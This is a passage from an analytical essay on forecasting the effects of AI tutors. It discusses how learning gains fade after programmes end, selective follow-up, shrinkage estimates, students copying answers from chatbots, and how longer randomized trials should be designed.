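Reading programmes, including tutoring, seem to keep somewhat less of their gains than the 68 percent that Watts and colleagues found across all programmes after 6 to 12 months. *Timing Matters* cites a meta-analysis by Sebastian Suggate in which the effect fell from 0.37 SD at the end of the programmes to 0.22 SD about eleven months later, so 59 percent of it remained. The meta-analysis included some studies without random assignment and did not follow each skill on the same test. Gains from phonics programmes faded considerably, while gains from reading comprehension programmes held or grew.

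Tutoring programmes differ widely in how well their gains last. Reading Recovery gives struggling first graders daily one-to-one lessons for several months. In a trial with 52 children, it had the largest initial effect of any programme in Watts and colleagues' collection, an average of 1.77 SD, though trials this small tend to exaggerate effects. A much larger American evaluation also found substantial gains in first grade. But when Henry May and colleagues followed students into third and fourth grade, those who had received Reading Recovery scored 0.19 to 0.43 SD lower on state reading tests than similar students who had not.

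May and colleagues based the later result on a comparison of children just above and just below the cut-off for admission to the programme. This is a weaker design than random assignment, and they could not trace many of the original students. The children who narrowly missed a place may also have received other help that lasted longer. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large gain in first grade ensures that a child will read well later.

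A trial by Benita Blachman and colleagues had more encouraging results. It gave second and third graders with reading difficulties eight months of intensive individual tutoring. A decade later, the tutored students were still more than half an SD ahead of the comparison group at recognising words, the main focus of the lessons. Differences on most other reading and spelling tests were too small to distinguish from chance. The follow-up included only 58 people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

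The most relevant example in mathematics is the tutoring in Chicago high schools that served as a model for the Personalized Learning Initiative. Students had tutoring every day for a whole school year. Jonathan Guryan and colleagues reported from two large randomized trials that participants gained between 0.18 and 0.40 SD, and that the benefits persisted into later school years.

Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a programme in two Indian cities in which young women from the community took children who were behind in reading and arithmetic out of class for part of the day and taught them basic skills. Over two years, this raised average test scores in the treated schools by 0.28 SD. A separate programme of computer-based mathematics practice raised mathematics scores by 0.47 SD. A year after the programmes ended, both gains had shrunk to about 0.10 SD among the children they were meant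 to help.

These cases are too few and too varied to estimate how much of a tutoring gain persists. They show that the average of about one-half covers outcomes as different as a lasting advantage and a reversal.

### Can a faded gain still matter in adulthood?

The most famous reason for hope is the Perry Preschool Project, which served disadvantaged children in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967. It raised their IQ scores substantially, but almost none of that gain remained by third grade. Decades later, the people who had attended earned more, were more likely to be employed and had committed fewer crimes than those randomly assigned to the comparison group.

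This summary overstates how well Perry shows that a vanished gain can return. The IQ gain faded, but Bailey and colleagues note that the children stayed noticeably ahead on achievement tests through childhood and adolescence. The adult benefits are also less certain than is often assumed, because Perry had only about 120 participants and analysts have used different parts of the sample and different outcomes. When Michael Anderson reanalysed the data in 2008, he found only weak support for the reduction in crime among boys, which accounts for much of the programme's estimated value to the public.

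Raj Chetty and colleagues found a similar pattern when they linked children from a far larger experiment to their adult tax records. In the 1980s, Project STAR randomly assigned more than 11,000 Tennessee children and their teachers to classrooms from kindergarten to third grade. Children assigned to a better classroom, judged by their classmates' test scores, did better on tests at the time. That advantage had faded by eighth grade, but at 27 they earned more, and more of them had gone to college. Smaller classes, the experiment's main treatment, also raised college attendance but had no clear effect on earnings.

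In later work on teachers, Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found that students taught for one year by a teacher who was good at raising test scores earned about 1 percent more at age 28, although much of the test-score gain faded within a few years. Students were not randomly assigned to teachers, so this result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between different teachers' students.

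Chetty and colleagues suggest that good early teaching also improves effort and behaviour, and that these gains last. But there is evidence that social and emotional gains fade as fast as academic ones, which makes this explanation less likely to hold in general. For Perry and other early programmes, researchers found that the measured changes in test scores and behaviour together fall well short of explaining the adult benefits.

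To learn how often this happens beyond a few famous cases, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, searched for every American randomized trial of a children's programme that had measured both immediate effects and effects in adulthood. From more than 7,000 abstracts, they identified 25 studies of 29 programmes, including Perry, Project STAR and several charter schools.

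| | At the end | 6 to 12 months later | 1 to 2 years later | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all outcomes | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Average over programmes | 0.14 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.04 SD |

The two rows differ because some programmes reported many more outcomes than others, so they count for more in the first. The second row is a better guide to what a typical programme achieves. Bailey and colleagues round its adult effect to about 0.05 SD, which in this sample corresponded to roughly 3 more people in every hundred enrolling in college. That would be a valuable return on a cheap programme, though modest compared with the effects claimed for Perry.

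In both rows, adult effects were about as large as the faded effects a year or two after the programme, so neither row shows an effect that disappears and then returns. Hart and colleagues explain why an effect can seem to do so. Suppose a gain in test scores falls from 0.20 SD to 0.02 SD, which is too small to be statistically significant, and college enrolment later rises by a significant 0.05 SD. Given the margin of error, both later figures could be estimates of the same small, persistent effect.

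Researchers are still largely guessing at how such effects reach adulthood. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a programme changes many things slightly, so that a child who reads a little better may also enjoy school more and get on better with teachers, and these small changes keep reinforcing one another after the original gain has shrunk. A temporary gain could also give a student a lasting opportunity. For example, a student whose scores are higher in the year that a selective school chooses its pupils may benefit from that school long after the score advantage has gone. Both explanations are plausible, but they are loose enough to fit almost any result.

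Programmes with larger gains at the end sometimes had larger effects in adulthood, but the relationship was not strong and did not appear in every analysis. With only 29 programmes, a moderate relationship would be hard to detect. The sample also provides little evidence about purely academic help, because all but two or three of the programmes aimed at social and emotional skills, most involved parents, and only one worked on cognitive skills alone. Faded gains can be followed by adult benefits, but nobody can yet predict from early test scores which programmes will produce those benefits.

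### Which trials get a follow-up?

Following students for years is expensive, and researchers can raise the money more easily when the first results look good. In the collection by Watts and colleagues, initial effects averaged 0.49 SD for outcomes that researchers followed for more than four years, compared with 0.30 SD overall. This selection can make persistence rates look higher or lower than they are.

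Following up only the trials that reached statistical significance can make fade-out look worse than it is. In the earlier example of an AI tutor with a true effect of 0.10 SD, small trials that reached significance reported 0.38 SD on average. Suppose the true effect doesn't fade at all. If the inflation came entirely from luck on the day of the first test, a second test in those trials would show about 0.10 SD, and only 26 percent of the gain would appear to have persisted. The real distortion is smaller, because some of the luck comes from which students happened to get the tutor, and that part would carry over to the second test.

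Selective reporting of follow-ups makes gains look more lasting than they are. A team that finds no lasting benefit may not publish, or may publish only the outcomes that lasted. Rosengarten and colleagues found little sign of selective reporting in results from the end of programmes. In the follow-ups, and especially after the first year, more results than expected were only just statistically significant, and small studies with small effects seemed to be missing. Watts and colleagues found no substantial evidence of selective reporting in the wider collection of studies, although there too the less precise studies reported larger effects.

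The average of 0.04 SD for adult outcomes may well be higher than the average for all programmes, because it includes only programmes that researchers thought worth following. Few research teams trace people for twenty years after a programme that seemed to have no effect at the start, and such a programme probably had little effect later.

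## Does the record of earlier programmes apply to AI tutors?

Most of the evidence on shrinking and fading effects comes from programmes that did not use AI. Forecasters who apply it to AI tutors treat those programmes as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to predict a new one. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from the SCALE Initiative, suggests checking the similarity by identifying which conditions of effective human tutoring a product reproduces, changes or drops. These conditions include frequent sessions, good instruction, help that fits the student, and a relationship that keeps the student coming back. AI tutors change enough of them that forecasters need to justify applying each part of the older record separately.

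### If access never ends

Persistence rates describe how much of a programme's effect remains after it stops, but a student might keep an AI tutor for life. Bailey and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that nobody is surprised when people regain weight after an exercise programme ends. They accept the point, but reply that advocates of education programmes usually promise benefits that outlast the teaching. An AI tutor that works only while students keep using it could still be worth buying, but the school would have to pay for it every year.

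However, students who still have access to an AI tutor don't always keep using it. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) describes cybersecurity students who had an AI tutor throughout a semester. They sent it 142,526 queries, yet 57.3 percent of those surveyed had stopped using it or cut back before the semester ended. Some may have needed less help as they learned more, but a forecast that assumes constant use would still be wrong.

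Fade-out could limit the gains even if students never stopped using the tutor. Suppose a tutor adds 0.10 SD every year, and half of the existing lead disappears each year. The lead is 0.10 SD after one year, 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 SD after two and 0.175 SD after three, and it never passes 0.10 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20 SD. Without fade-out, twelve years of schooling with the tutor would produce a lead of 1.2 SD. The assumption that half disappears comes from programmes that had ended, and a tutor that keeps reviewing old material might preserve more of the lead.

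Schools buy tutors because they want students to be able to follow the next lesson or notice a wrong answer by themselves. Fade-out therefore matters even if students will always have access to AI. Someone could argue that permanent access makes unassisted skill unnecessary, but then most of the tutoring would be unnecessary too, since a chatbot that simply gives answers would do just as well.

An experiment could settle much of this. After all the students had used an AI tutor for a year, a randomly chosen half would keep it and the rest would lose it. A year later, everyone would take a test without AI. If the students who kept the tutor did much better, the persistence rates from earlier programmes would be too low for tutors that schools keep running.

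### What software copies and what it doesn't

Human tutoring programmes have to find more good tutors as they grow, which is one cause of declining effects. AI tutors avoid this problem because every school gets the same software. Earlier learning software had the same advantage, but its record is mixed. The US government's trials in 132 schools found no significant gains in the first year, while Mindspark produced large gains in Rajasthan, where each computer lab had a supervisor.

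Oreopoulos and Low distinguish between features built into a product and support from a research team. Khan Academy uses each student's test scores to choose exercises in every school that adopts it, but the research team's support may not be available elsewhere. Software also can't ensure that a school runs its sessions. Oreopoulos and Low started with 20 schools and excluded two, one because staff had moved students between grades, against the random assignment, and the other because staffing problems had left it without a working remedial programme. A district that buys the software for all its schools can't exclude the ones that struggle to use it.

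Motivation also often depends on people. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports that students spent 25 to 31 percent more time on the practice platform IXL after human tutors joined. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes during the year may explain part of the increase. Human tutors also supervised LearnLM in the British trial, and a school that bought LearnLM would not get those tutors.

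Even the software changes quickly. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 experiments that Khan Academy ran on Khanmigo in five months, launching changes that improved its results. A school that buys a product after reading a trial therefore gets a later version than the one tested, probably a better one.

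The copying argument would be much stronger if an AI tutor had the same effect in several hundred schools with ordinary support as in its first trial. If the effect shrank, a shortage of tutors could not be the reason.

### Do better models make old trials obsolete?

Trials that used older models, such as the error-prone GPT-4 in the Turkish trial, may understate what AI tutors can do now. How much they understate it depends on whether poor answers held students back. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is already good enough for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

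*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared many models directly. It randomly assigned 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos. Everyone took a test before and after the hour, modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The models behind the AI tutors cost from 7 cents to $21 per session.

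Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points across the AI tutors, compared with 14.9 for human tutors and 7.8 for the videos. Gains did not differ significantly among the 12 AI tutors that taught both mathematics and verbal skills (p = 0.755), although expert human tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others. Better lesson plans did not detectably produce more learning, even though the participants were paid $50 and the analysis excluded people who had barely used the AI.

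The choice of model may still matter despite this result. Each AI tutor had only about 160 sessions, so the margin of error for the difference between any two was a little over 3 points, more than half of AI tutoring's average 6-point advantage over the videos. All the models were also recent, and everyone took the final test straight after the session.

Khan Academy has compared successive models in its live product. When Udeshi and colleagues switched Khanmigo's replies from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1, it gave away answers 97 percent less often, and conversations became about 10 percent longer. The researchers report no significant change in how often students then solved the next question without help. Using the newer model to check the mathematics raised that rate by 3.4 percent, with a margin of error just as large. Giving the tutor a student's recent exercise history, a simple form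 of memory, also raised it by 3.4 percent, but the margin of error included zero.

Together, the changes made over those five months raised success on the next question by 10 percent. The improvement is worthwhile, but students answered that question in the same session. The success rate also depends partly on who is using the tutor. It rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because students who practise during holidays are more motivated.

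A tutor that starts the conversation could help students who don't ask for help. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, tested this with 117 adults who solved calculus problems on paper. One version of the tutor, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, only answered messages. Another could also see the page through a phone camera when someone asked for help, and a third kept watching and offered help unprompted. All three groups improved, with no detectable difference in their unassisted scores. With about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 SD.

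The experiment with 6,997 middle-school students was more likely to detect a small gain, and its AI also intervened without being asked. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that after a mistake, students with the AI needed fewer attempts to answer correctly but took longer. The only gain a week later was about 3 percentage points on a single question, and it appeared under the rule requiring three correct answers in a row.

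Better technology may still increase engagement. In StudentBench's mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when replies were faster. In one of Khan Academy's randomized experiments, a change that cut the time to a full reply by a third also made conversations about 5 percent longer. So engagement and model quality are partly linked, though neither result shows that faster replies produce lasting learning.

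Northcutt and colleagues warn that models can become outdated before researchers finish a study of retention. Counting only trials that used the latest model would rule out every long trial. Findings about a model's errors may be out of date within a year, but findings about whether students ask for help or teachers make time for practice should last longer. To measure how quickly trial results go out of date, researchers could randomly assign students to an old or a current model inside the same tutor and test them without AI months later.

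### When comparison students use AI too

Before ChatGPT, comparison students had no chatbot to ask for help. Many now have one, and researchers can't easily stop them from using it. Oreopoulos and Low note that a trial will understate a treatment's benefit if the treatment also reaches the comparison group. General-purpose chatbots can lead a trial to understate or overstate the benefit, because some comparison students learn from them and others copy answers.

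Suppose students without any AI would average 60 points on a supervised exam, with an SD of 15, and an AI tutor adds 3 points, or 0.20 SD. Suppose also that using a chatbot outside the trial raises scores by another 3 points for students who learn from it and lowers them by 3 points for students who copy its answers.

| Chatbot use outside the trial | AI tutor group | Comparison group | Effect the trial finds |
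|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 60.0 | 0.20 SD |
| 60% of comparison students learn from one | 63.0 | 61.8 | 0.08 SD |
| All comparison students learn from one | 63.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| 60% of comparison students copy from one | 63.0 | 58.2 | 0.32 SD |
| 60% of both groups copy from one | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.20 SD |

If all the comparison students learn from a chatbot, the trial finds no effect, although both groups know more than they would without AI. If 60 percent of each group copy, the trial finds the full 0.20 SD, but the tutored students score only 1.2 points higher than they would without AI, and the comparison students score 1.8 points lower.

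A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs to know the difference between the two groups, since its students will have chatbots anyway. That difference can't show how AI as a whole has changed learning. Researchers need comparisons over time for that, like the one using ALEKS records, but such comparisons are harder to interpret. The difference between the groups will also change as students' habits change, so a trial can go out of date even if the tutor stays the same.

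Comparison students in earlier trials often had other help, such as practice software, but a school usually knew what it had provided. A school has no such record when students use a chatbot on their own phones. In Tennessee, comparison students had almost no conversations with Khanmigo, but that count does not include any use of ChatGPT at home. A trial that recorded all AI use in both groups would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

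### When the AI does the work

Some earlier programmes, such as the computer lessons in Gujarat, did harm. AI adds a different risk because it can do the exercises that students are supposed to learn from. Students who skipped most earlier kinds of tutoring missed a chance to learn, but low use of an AI that hands out answers may protect them. A campaign to increase use could then make the harm worse.

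Designers can reduce this risk, as they did with GPT Tutor in Turkey, but students look for ways around the safeguards. Udeshi and colleagues found that whenever they made Khanmigo better at withholding answers, students soon discovered new ways to get them, which undid part of the improvement. One change cut the answers it gave away by 86 percent, but students' cognitive engagement, a measure of how actively they think during a conversation, fell by 18 percent. Engagement probably fell because more students kept asking for the answer. Students who can't get an answer from the school's tutor can also open another chatbot.

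A forecast should therefore allow for a negative effect. Suppose students who use an AI to practise gain 0.15 SD, and students who use it to copy lose 0.19 SD, the loss with GPT Base in Turkey. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.05 SD if 30 percent copy, and −0.02 SD if half do. Researchers could find out whether a real tutor's average effect is positive or negative by randomly requiring some classes to use it more and then testing everyone without AI.

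### Which lessons carry over?

The lessons about research methods apply most clearly to AI tutors. Small samples, tests written around the lesson and unpublished null results inflate estimates of any treatment's effect, and the reviews of ChatGPT already show these problems. The finding that schools struggle to get students to use what they buy applies almost as clearly, because several AI trials have found the same thing.

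Fade-out probably happens with AI tutors too, since comparison students keep learning whether a person or an AI taught the others. The usual rate of fade-out is less certain to apply. It comes mainly from studies of young children in reading and social programmes that ended, so it is only a rough guide to teenagers who use an AI tutor for years.

Human tutoring becomes less effective as programmes grow, but this is a weaker guide to how AI tutoring will fare, because some of the decline may come from problems with hiring and scheduling tutors that software avoids. The assumption that more use will do more good is the least secure, because the benefit of using AI depends on whether students are practising or copying.

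## How should a reader turn a trial result into a forecast?

Suppose a school is considering an AI tutor, and a randomized trial of it reports a gain of 0.30 SD. The school wants to know how much more its own students would know after a year with the tutor, and how much of that advantage would remain a year after they stopped using it. It can estimate both with a short calculation that combines the trial result with the record of earlier programmes, but it first has to find out what the 0.30 SD measures.

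### Six questions about the trial

1. What did the comparison students do? The forecast should compare the tutor with whatever the school would otherwise use. Suppose the comparison students got no extra help, but the school already has practice software that raises scores by 0.10 SD. Replacing that software with the tutor would then add only about 0.20 SD. If the trial compared the tutor with good software and the school has none, the forecast should go up.

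2. Who took the test, and with what help? Scores that students earned with the AI open don't belong in a forecast of learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes students who were learning to write proofs. Those randomly assigned earlier access to AI got higher homework scores but had no detectable advantage on a midterm without it. Readers should also check how many students missed the final test. If one group lost many more than the other, the estimate could be wrong in either direction, and the forecast needs a wider range.

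3. How long after the teaching did students take the test? Going by Guru and the Middlebury experiment, about half of an immediate gain from a short session remains after a week or two. A test at the end of a long programme needs less correction, because students have already had months to forget the early lessons.

4. Who wrote the test? If the researchers or developers did, and the school cares about a broad exam, halving the effect is a reasonable start, since effects on such tests have been about twice as large as on independent ones. The standard error should be halved too. A quiz on a single lesson may deserve a bigger cut.

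5. How many units did the researchers randomize? With 477 students randomized individually, the standard error is about 0.09 SD. If the same students attend 11 schools and the researchers randomize whole schools, it rises to about 0.16 SD, even if only 5 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools. Some papers randomize schools and still report the smaller figure. A larger standard error leaves the estimate unchanged, but the trial should then count for less in the forecast.

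6. How much did students use the tutor? An intention-to-treat effect already reflects use during the trial, so it needs no change if the school expects similar use. Otherwise the school can multiply the effect on participants by the participation it expects. In the second year in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low estimated 0.142 SD for a full year of participation. A school whose students would take part for 30 percent of the year could expect about 0.142 × 0.30 = 0.04 SD.

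Heavy use of an AI tutor is not in itself a good sign. In the study of proofs, less confident students sent the AI more messages, and students who sent more messages tended to score lower on the exam.

### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose the answers are all favourable: students took an independent exam without AI at the end of the year, and the comparison group had what the school offers now. The estimate of 0.30 SD is still partly due to chance. Shrinkage allows for this by pulling the estimate towards a prior, which is what the reader would have expected before seeing the trial. The prior has a mean and a spread, and the spread describes how much true effects differ between programmes.

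forecast = prior mean + w × (trial estimate − prior mean)

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise trial and close to 0 for a noisy one.

For example, if the prior mean is 0.06 SD, the average in the 141 large trials, and the spread is 0.10 SD, about two-thirds of programmes would have true effects between −0.04 and 0.16 SD. If a trial reports an effect of 0.30 SD with a standard error of 0.16 SD, which is typical with 160 students, the weight on its result is w = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.16²) = 0.28. The forecast is 0.06 + 0.28 × (0.30 − 0.06) = 0.13 SD, less than half the reported effect.

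| Reported effect | Standard error | Prior spread | Weight on the trial | Forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.28 | 0.13 SD | −0.04 to 0.29 SD |
| 0.30 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.86 | 0.27 SD | 0.19 to 0.34 SD |
| 0.30 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.61 | 0.21 SD | −0.04 to 0.45 SD |

A spread of 0.20 SD suits a reader who thinks that programmes differ a lot and that a true effect of 0.30 SD is not unusual. Two people who agree on every fact about the small trial can therefore forecast different effects, 0.13 and 0.21 SD. With a standard error of 0.04 SD, their forecasts would be 0.27 and 0.29 SD, so a precise trial nearly eliminates the difference.

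The forecast also depends on the prior mean. The largest human tutoring programmes averaged 0.16 SD, and using that as the prior mean with the narrower spread raises the small trial's forecast from 0.13 to 0.20 SD. A reader who thinks AI tutors will do better than earlier programmes can choose a higher mean or a wider spread, but should do so before looking at the result.

Published effects vary partly by chance, so they are more spread out than the true effects. If the estimates in a collection of trials have an SD of 0.13 and a typical standard error of 0.08, the true effects have a spread of √(0.13² − 0.08²), or about 0.10 SD.

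*The BASIE Framework for Interpreting Findings from Impact Evaluations* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022), an official American guide to this approach, presents it to education researchers as an alternative to significance testing. According to CREATE Adult Skills, the guide advises researchers to base the prior on existing studies, such as those in the What Works Clearinghouse, and to report both the ordinary estimate and the shrunken one. Developers ran or paid for many of the clearinghouse's studies, so a simple average of their results would probably be too high to base the prior on.

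Readers who skip the prior and treat 0.30 SD as the most likely effect are assuming that, before the trial, an effect of 3 SD was as likely as one of 0.03 SD. On that assumption, the small trial implies a 73 percent chance that the true effect exceeds 0.20 SD. If the prior is centered on 0.06 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD, the chance is about 20 percent.

The questions about the test and the comparison group matter most for precise trials. Shrinkage corrects for chance error, and a large trial has little of it, so most of the inflation from a generous test stays in the forecast. Suppose the developers wrote the test, so the reader halves the estimate and its standard error before shrinking. The precise trial's forecast falls from 0.27 to 0.15 SD. The small trial's forecast falls only from 0.13 to 0.11 SD, because shrinkage had already discounted most of its result.

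### Discounting twice

A careful reader can also make the forecast too low by counting the same loss twice. Suppose someone halves the forecast of 0.13 SD because programmes get worse as they grow, then multiplies by 0.6 because only 60 percent of students will take part. The result is 0.04 SD, and both cuts are probably mistakes. The prior mean comes from large trials in ordinary schools, so it already includes losses from scale. If the 0.30 SD was an intention-to-treat effect, it already includes the effect of low take-up.

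The less weight a forecast gives to the trial, the more it already accounts for the loss from scale, because the prior comes from large trials. The small trial has a weight of 0.28, so its forecast mostly reflects those large trials. The precise trial has a weight of 0.86, so its forecast of 0.27 SD mostly reflects the trial itself. If research staff ran every session in that trial, a school without such staff should still reduce the forecast. A prior drawn from small trials would also need to be reduced to account for scale.

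If the prior is about right, readers don't need a separate discount for journals' preference for significant results. When a trial is published because of a lucky result, its estimate is too high, and shrinkage already lowers it by the right amount on average. But the prior has to come from trials that researchers published regardless of the result, because its mean will be too high if null results are missing.

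### A year after the programme ends

A reader can forecast the effect a year after students stop using the tutor by multiplying the end-of-programme forecast by a persistence rate. The rule of thumb from Watts and colleagues is to halve the end-of-programme forecast, which turns 0.13 SD into about 0.06 SD. Their full formula gives 0.06 + 0.46 × 0.13 = 0.12 SD, but the constant of 0.06 may not hold when a programme expands.

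Halving the 0.13 SD may correct for luck twice. Watts and colleagues fitted their formula to measured effects, which tend to be too high when they are large. Some of the drop they found at follow-up was therefore probably due to luck, which shrinkage has already removed from the 0.13 SD. The average effects in their collection fell less, with about 70 percent remaining after 6 to 12 months. Applying that percentage gives a forecast of 0.09 SD, so a reasonable central estimate is between 0.06 and 0.09 SD.

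The range of a forecast matters more than its centre. Watts and colleagues estimate that persistence rates vary between programmes with an SD of about 0.24. If the average rate is 50 percent, there is an 80 percent chance that the effect a year later will be between about zero and 0.14 SD. With the wider prior, the top of the range rises to about 0.22 SD. This forecast could reasonably justify buying a $15 tool, but it would be a weak case for spending $1,200 per student.

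A school that keeps the tutor running should skip this step.

### From one tutor to a whole population

A country could buy an AI tutor that works and still see its students learn less, because students also use other AI, mostly unsupervised. To forecast the effect on a population's skills, multiply the effect of each kind of AI use by its share of learning time, then add up the results. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

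| How students spend their learning time | Effect on what they study this way | Mostly explanations | More copying | More copying and more tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Practising with an AI tutor | +0.15 SD | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Asking a chatbot to explain | +0.10 SD | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Copying a chatbot's answers | −0.20 SD | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Average effect | – | +0.015 SD | −0.015 SD | 0 |

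If students shift a tenth of their learning time from explanations to copying, a small average gain becomes a small loss. Doubling the time they spend with the AI tutor then only brings the average back to zero. The tutor works equally well in all three cases, so a trial of it would measure the same 0.15 SD effect each time.

The effects in the table are uncertain. The figure for copying is close to the loss with GPT Base in Turkey, but some experiments have found larger losses from AI use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites one by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 0.74 SD lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI. Engineers who engaged with the material seemed to lose less than those who delegated the work, but they chose how to use the AI, and those who engaged may already have been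 stronger or more motivated learners.

The shares of learning time are even harder to establish. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which 20 to 34 percent of college students admitted using AI to cheat, but it is unclear whether they did so once or regularly. Chat logs are more direct evidence, but researchers still have to interpret them. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the Middlebury students' conversations and classed 32 percent of AI users as having the AI do the work for them. In the October version of the paper, they put the figure at 9 percent, with another 27 percent mixing this with other uses. Uncertainty this large could change the sign of the total in the table.

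Exam results suggest that unsupervised use deserves attention. *Argus* (2026) compares signs of AI-written homework with students' exam scores in the same course. The correlation was −0.24 in spring 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. This doesn't prove that AI lowered the scores, because struggling students may be more likely to have AI do their homework. The correlation may also have strengthened because AI use spread, not because it became more harmful. When hardly anyone uses AI, differences in use can't explain much of the variation in scores.

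AI can also change how long students study, which the Middlebury experiment was not designed to measure. If students learn 10 percent more per hour but study 15 percent fewer hours, they learn 6.5 percent less (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Contractor and Reyes therefore don't think their results imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

College students would have to learn about 37 percent more per minute from word problems to make up for the 27 percent fall in time spent on them in the ALEKS records.

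### How well do experts predict trial results?

Expert judgement is another possible source for a prior. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions of research findings. In the 66 projects with available results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

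Academics were somewhat more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to people with a good record and shrinking the forecasts. For a school, this suggests asking several people for their predictions before anyone reads the trial, averaging the answers and lowering the average.

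*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters overestimated a trial's effects, and that telling them about a pilot with null results did not change their predictions. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to evidence that the treatment didn't work.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how people combine their expectations with new results. Policymakers, researchers and aid agency staff, about 400 people in all according to a World Bank presentation, estimated how likely various effects of a development programme were, saw evaluation results, and then revised their estimates. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size and precision of the results and compared the revisions with what a weighting formula like the one above would give.

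People changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and they gave too little weight to precision. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the formula implies, with a range 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. But a sample size can mislead if a trial randomized whole schools, so a summary for a school board should also give the number of schools.

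Predicting change across a whole society is harder than predicting a trial's result. The UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which social scientists made monthly forecasts of social trends. On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical methods such as historical averages.

Predictions about how widely students will use AI tutors have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Khan hoped students would use Khanmigo more than they did, while Google's team underestimated uptake in Sierra Leone.

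At the end of their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had answered correctly a week after studying, and how many they would have if they had been in the other group. Students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.8 points. The measured gain was 5.1 points in the July analysis and 3.9 in the October version.

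Experience with the AI may have made the students' estimates more realistic, but it did not for the students who practised with GPT Tutor in Turkey.

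## What should longer trials measure, and how should they be designed?

Forecasts of what AI tutors will achieve span a wide range, largely because researchers have rarely retested students more than a few weeks after the tutoring. Walker and colleagues call for future studies that test students after they lose access to the AI and check whether gains last and carry over to other work. A two-year trial of this kind would need more tests, more students and a different method of random assignment from most trials so far.

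### What to test, and when

| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The skill the tutor taught | Supervised test without AI, equally long and hard each time | End of the programme, then after a few months, one year and two years |
| Transfer | Topics the tutor never covered, and an independent exam | End of the programme and every year after |
| Work done with AI | Difficult tasks, with the same AI for every student | End of the programme and a year later |
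| Judging AI output | Solutions to accept or reject, some of them wrong | End of the programme and a year later |
| Motivation and study habits | Surveys, hours of study, optional work attempted | Before the programme and every term |
| Later courses and attainment | School and government records | Every year |

The measure in the first row matters most, and it needs to be taken on several dates because results can change even within a single course. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Ozturk and colleagues in a large online course in Turkey, where personalized AI messages modestly improved midterm results but did not significantly improve final exam scores.

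Longer trials should measure motivation as well as test scores, because motivation can change when scores don't. In another Turkish trial, by Sungu and colleagues, secondary teachers received an AI tool and used it mainly to produce teaching materials. Their students became less motivated, but test scores didn't change significantly overall. Measuring only scores would have missed the drop in motivation, which might cause students to fall behind a year later. Students' own reports are often unreliable, so researchers should also record what students do, such as whether they try optional problems or sign up for a harder course.

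School and government records cost much less than new tests, and they include students who have moved to another school. Researchers need permission to use them, which is much easier to get at the start of a trial than five years later.

### Skill with AI or without it?

People disagree about whether tests without AI should come first in the table. One side argues that today's students will work with AI for most of their lives, so an exam without it measures how they perform in a situation they will seldom face. Using AI well is also a skill. In an experiment by Anand and Idan with 179 undergraduates, which Walker and colleagues summarize, students who were better at prompting an AI and checking its answers learned more from it. A tutor that taught these skills could be worth buying even if exam scores without AI stayed the same.

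Others reply that a score earned with AI may be a poor measure of the student's own ability. Chen and colleagues gave a programming task to 24 Canadian undergraduates. Beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the code. As models improve, every student's assisted score will approach the AI's own score, and the test will stop distinguishing between students. People may also need to know a subject to notice when an AI is wrong about it.

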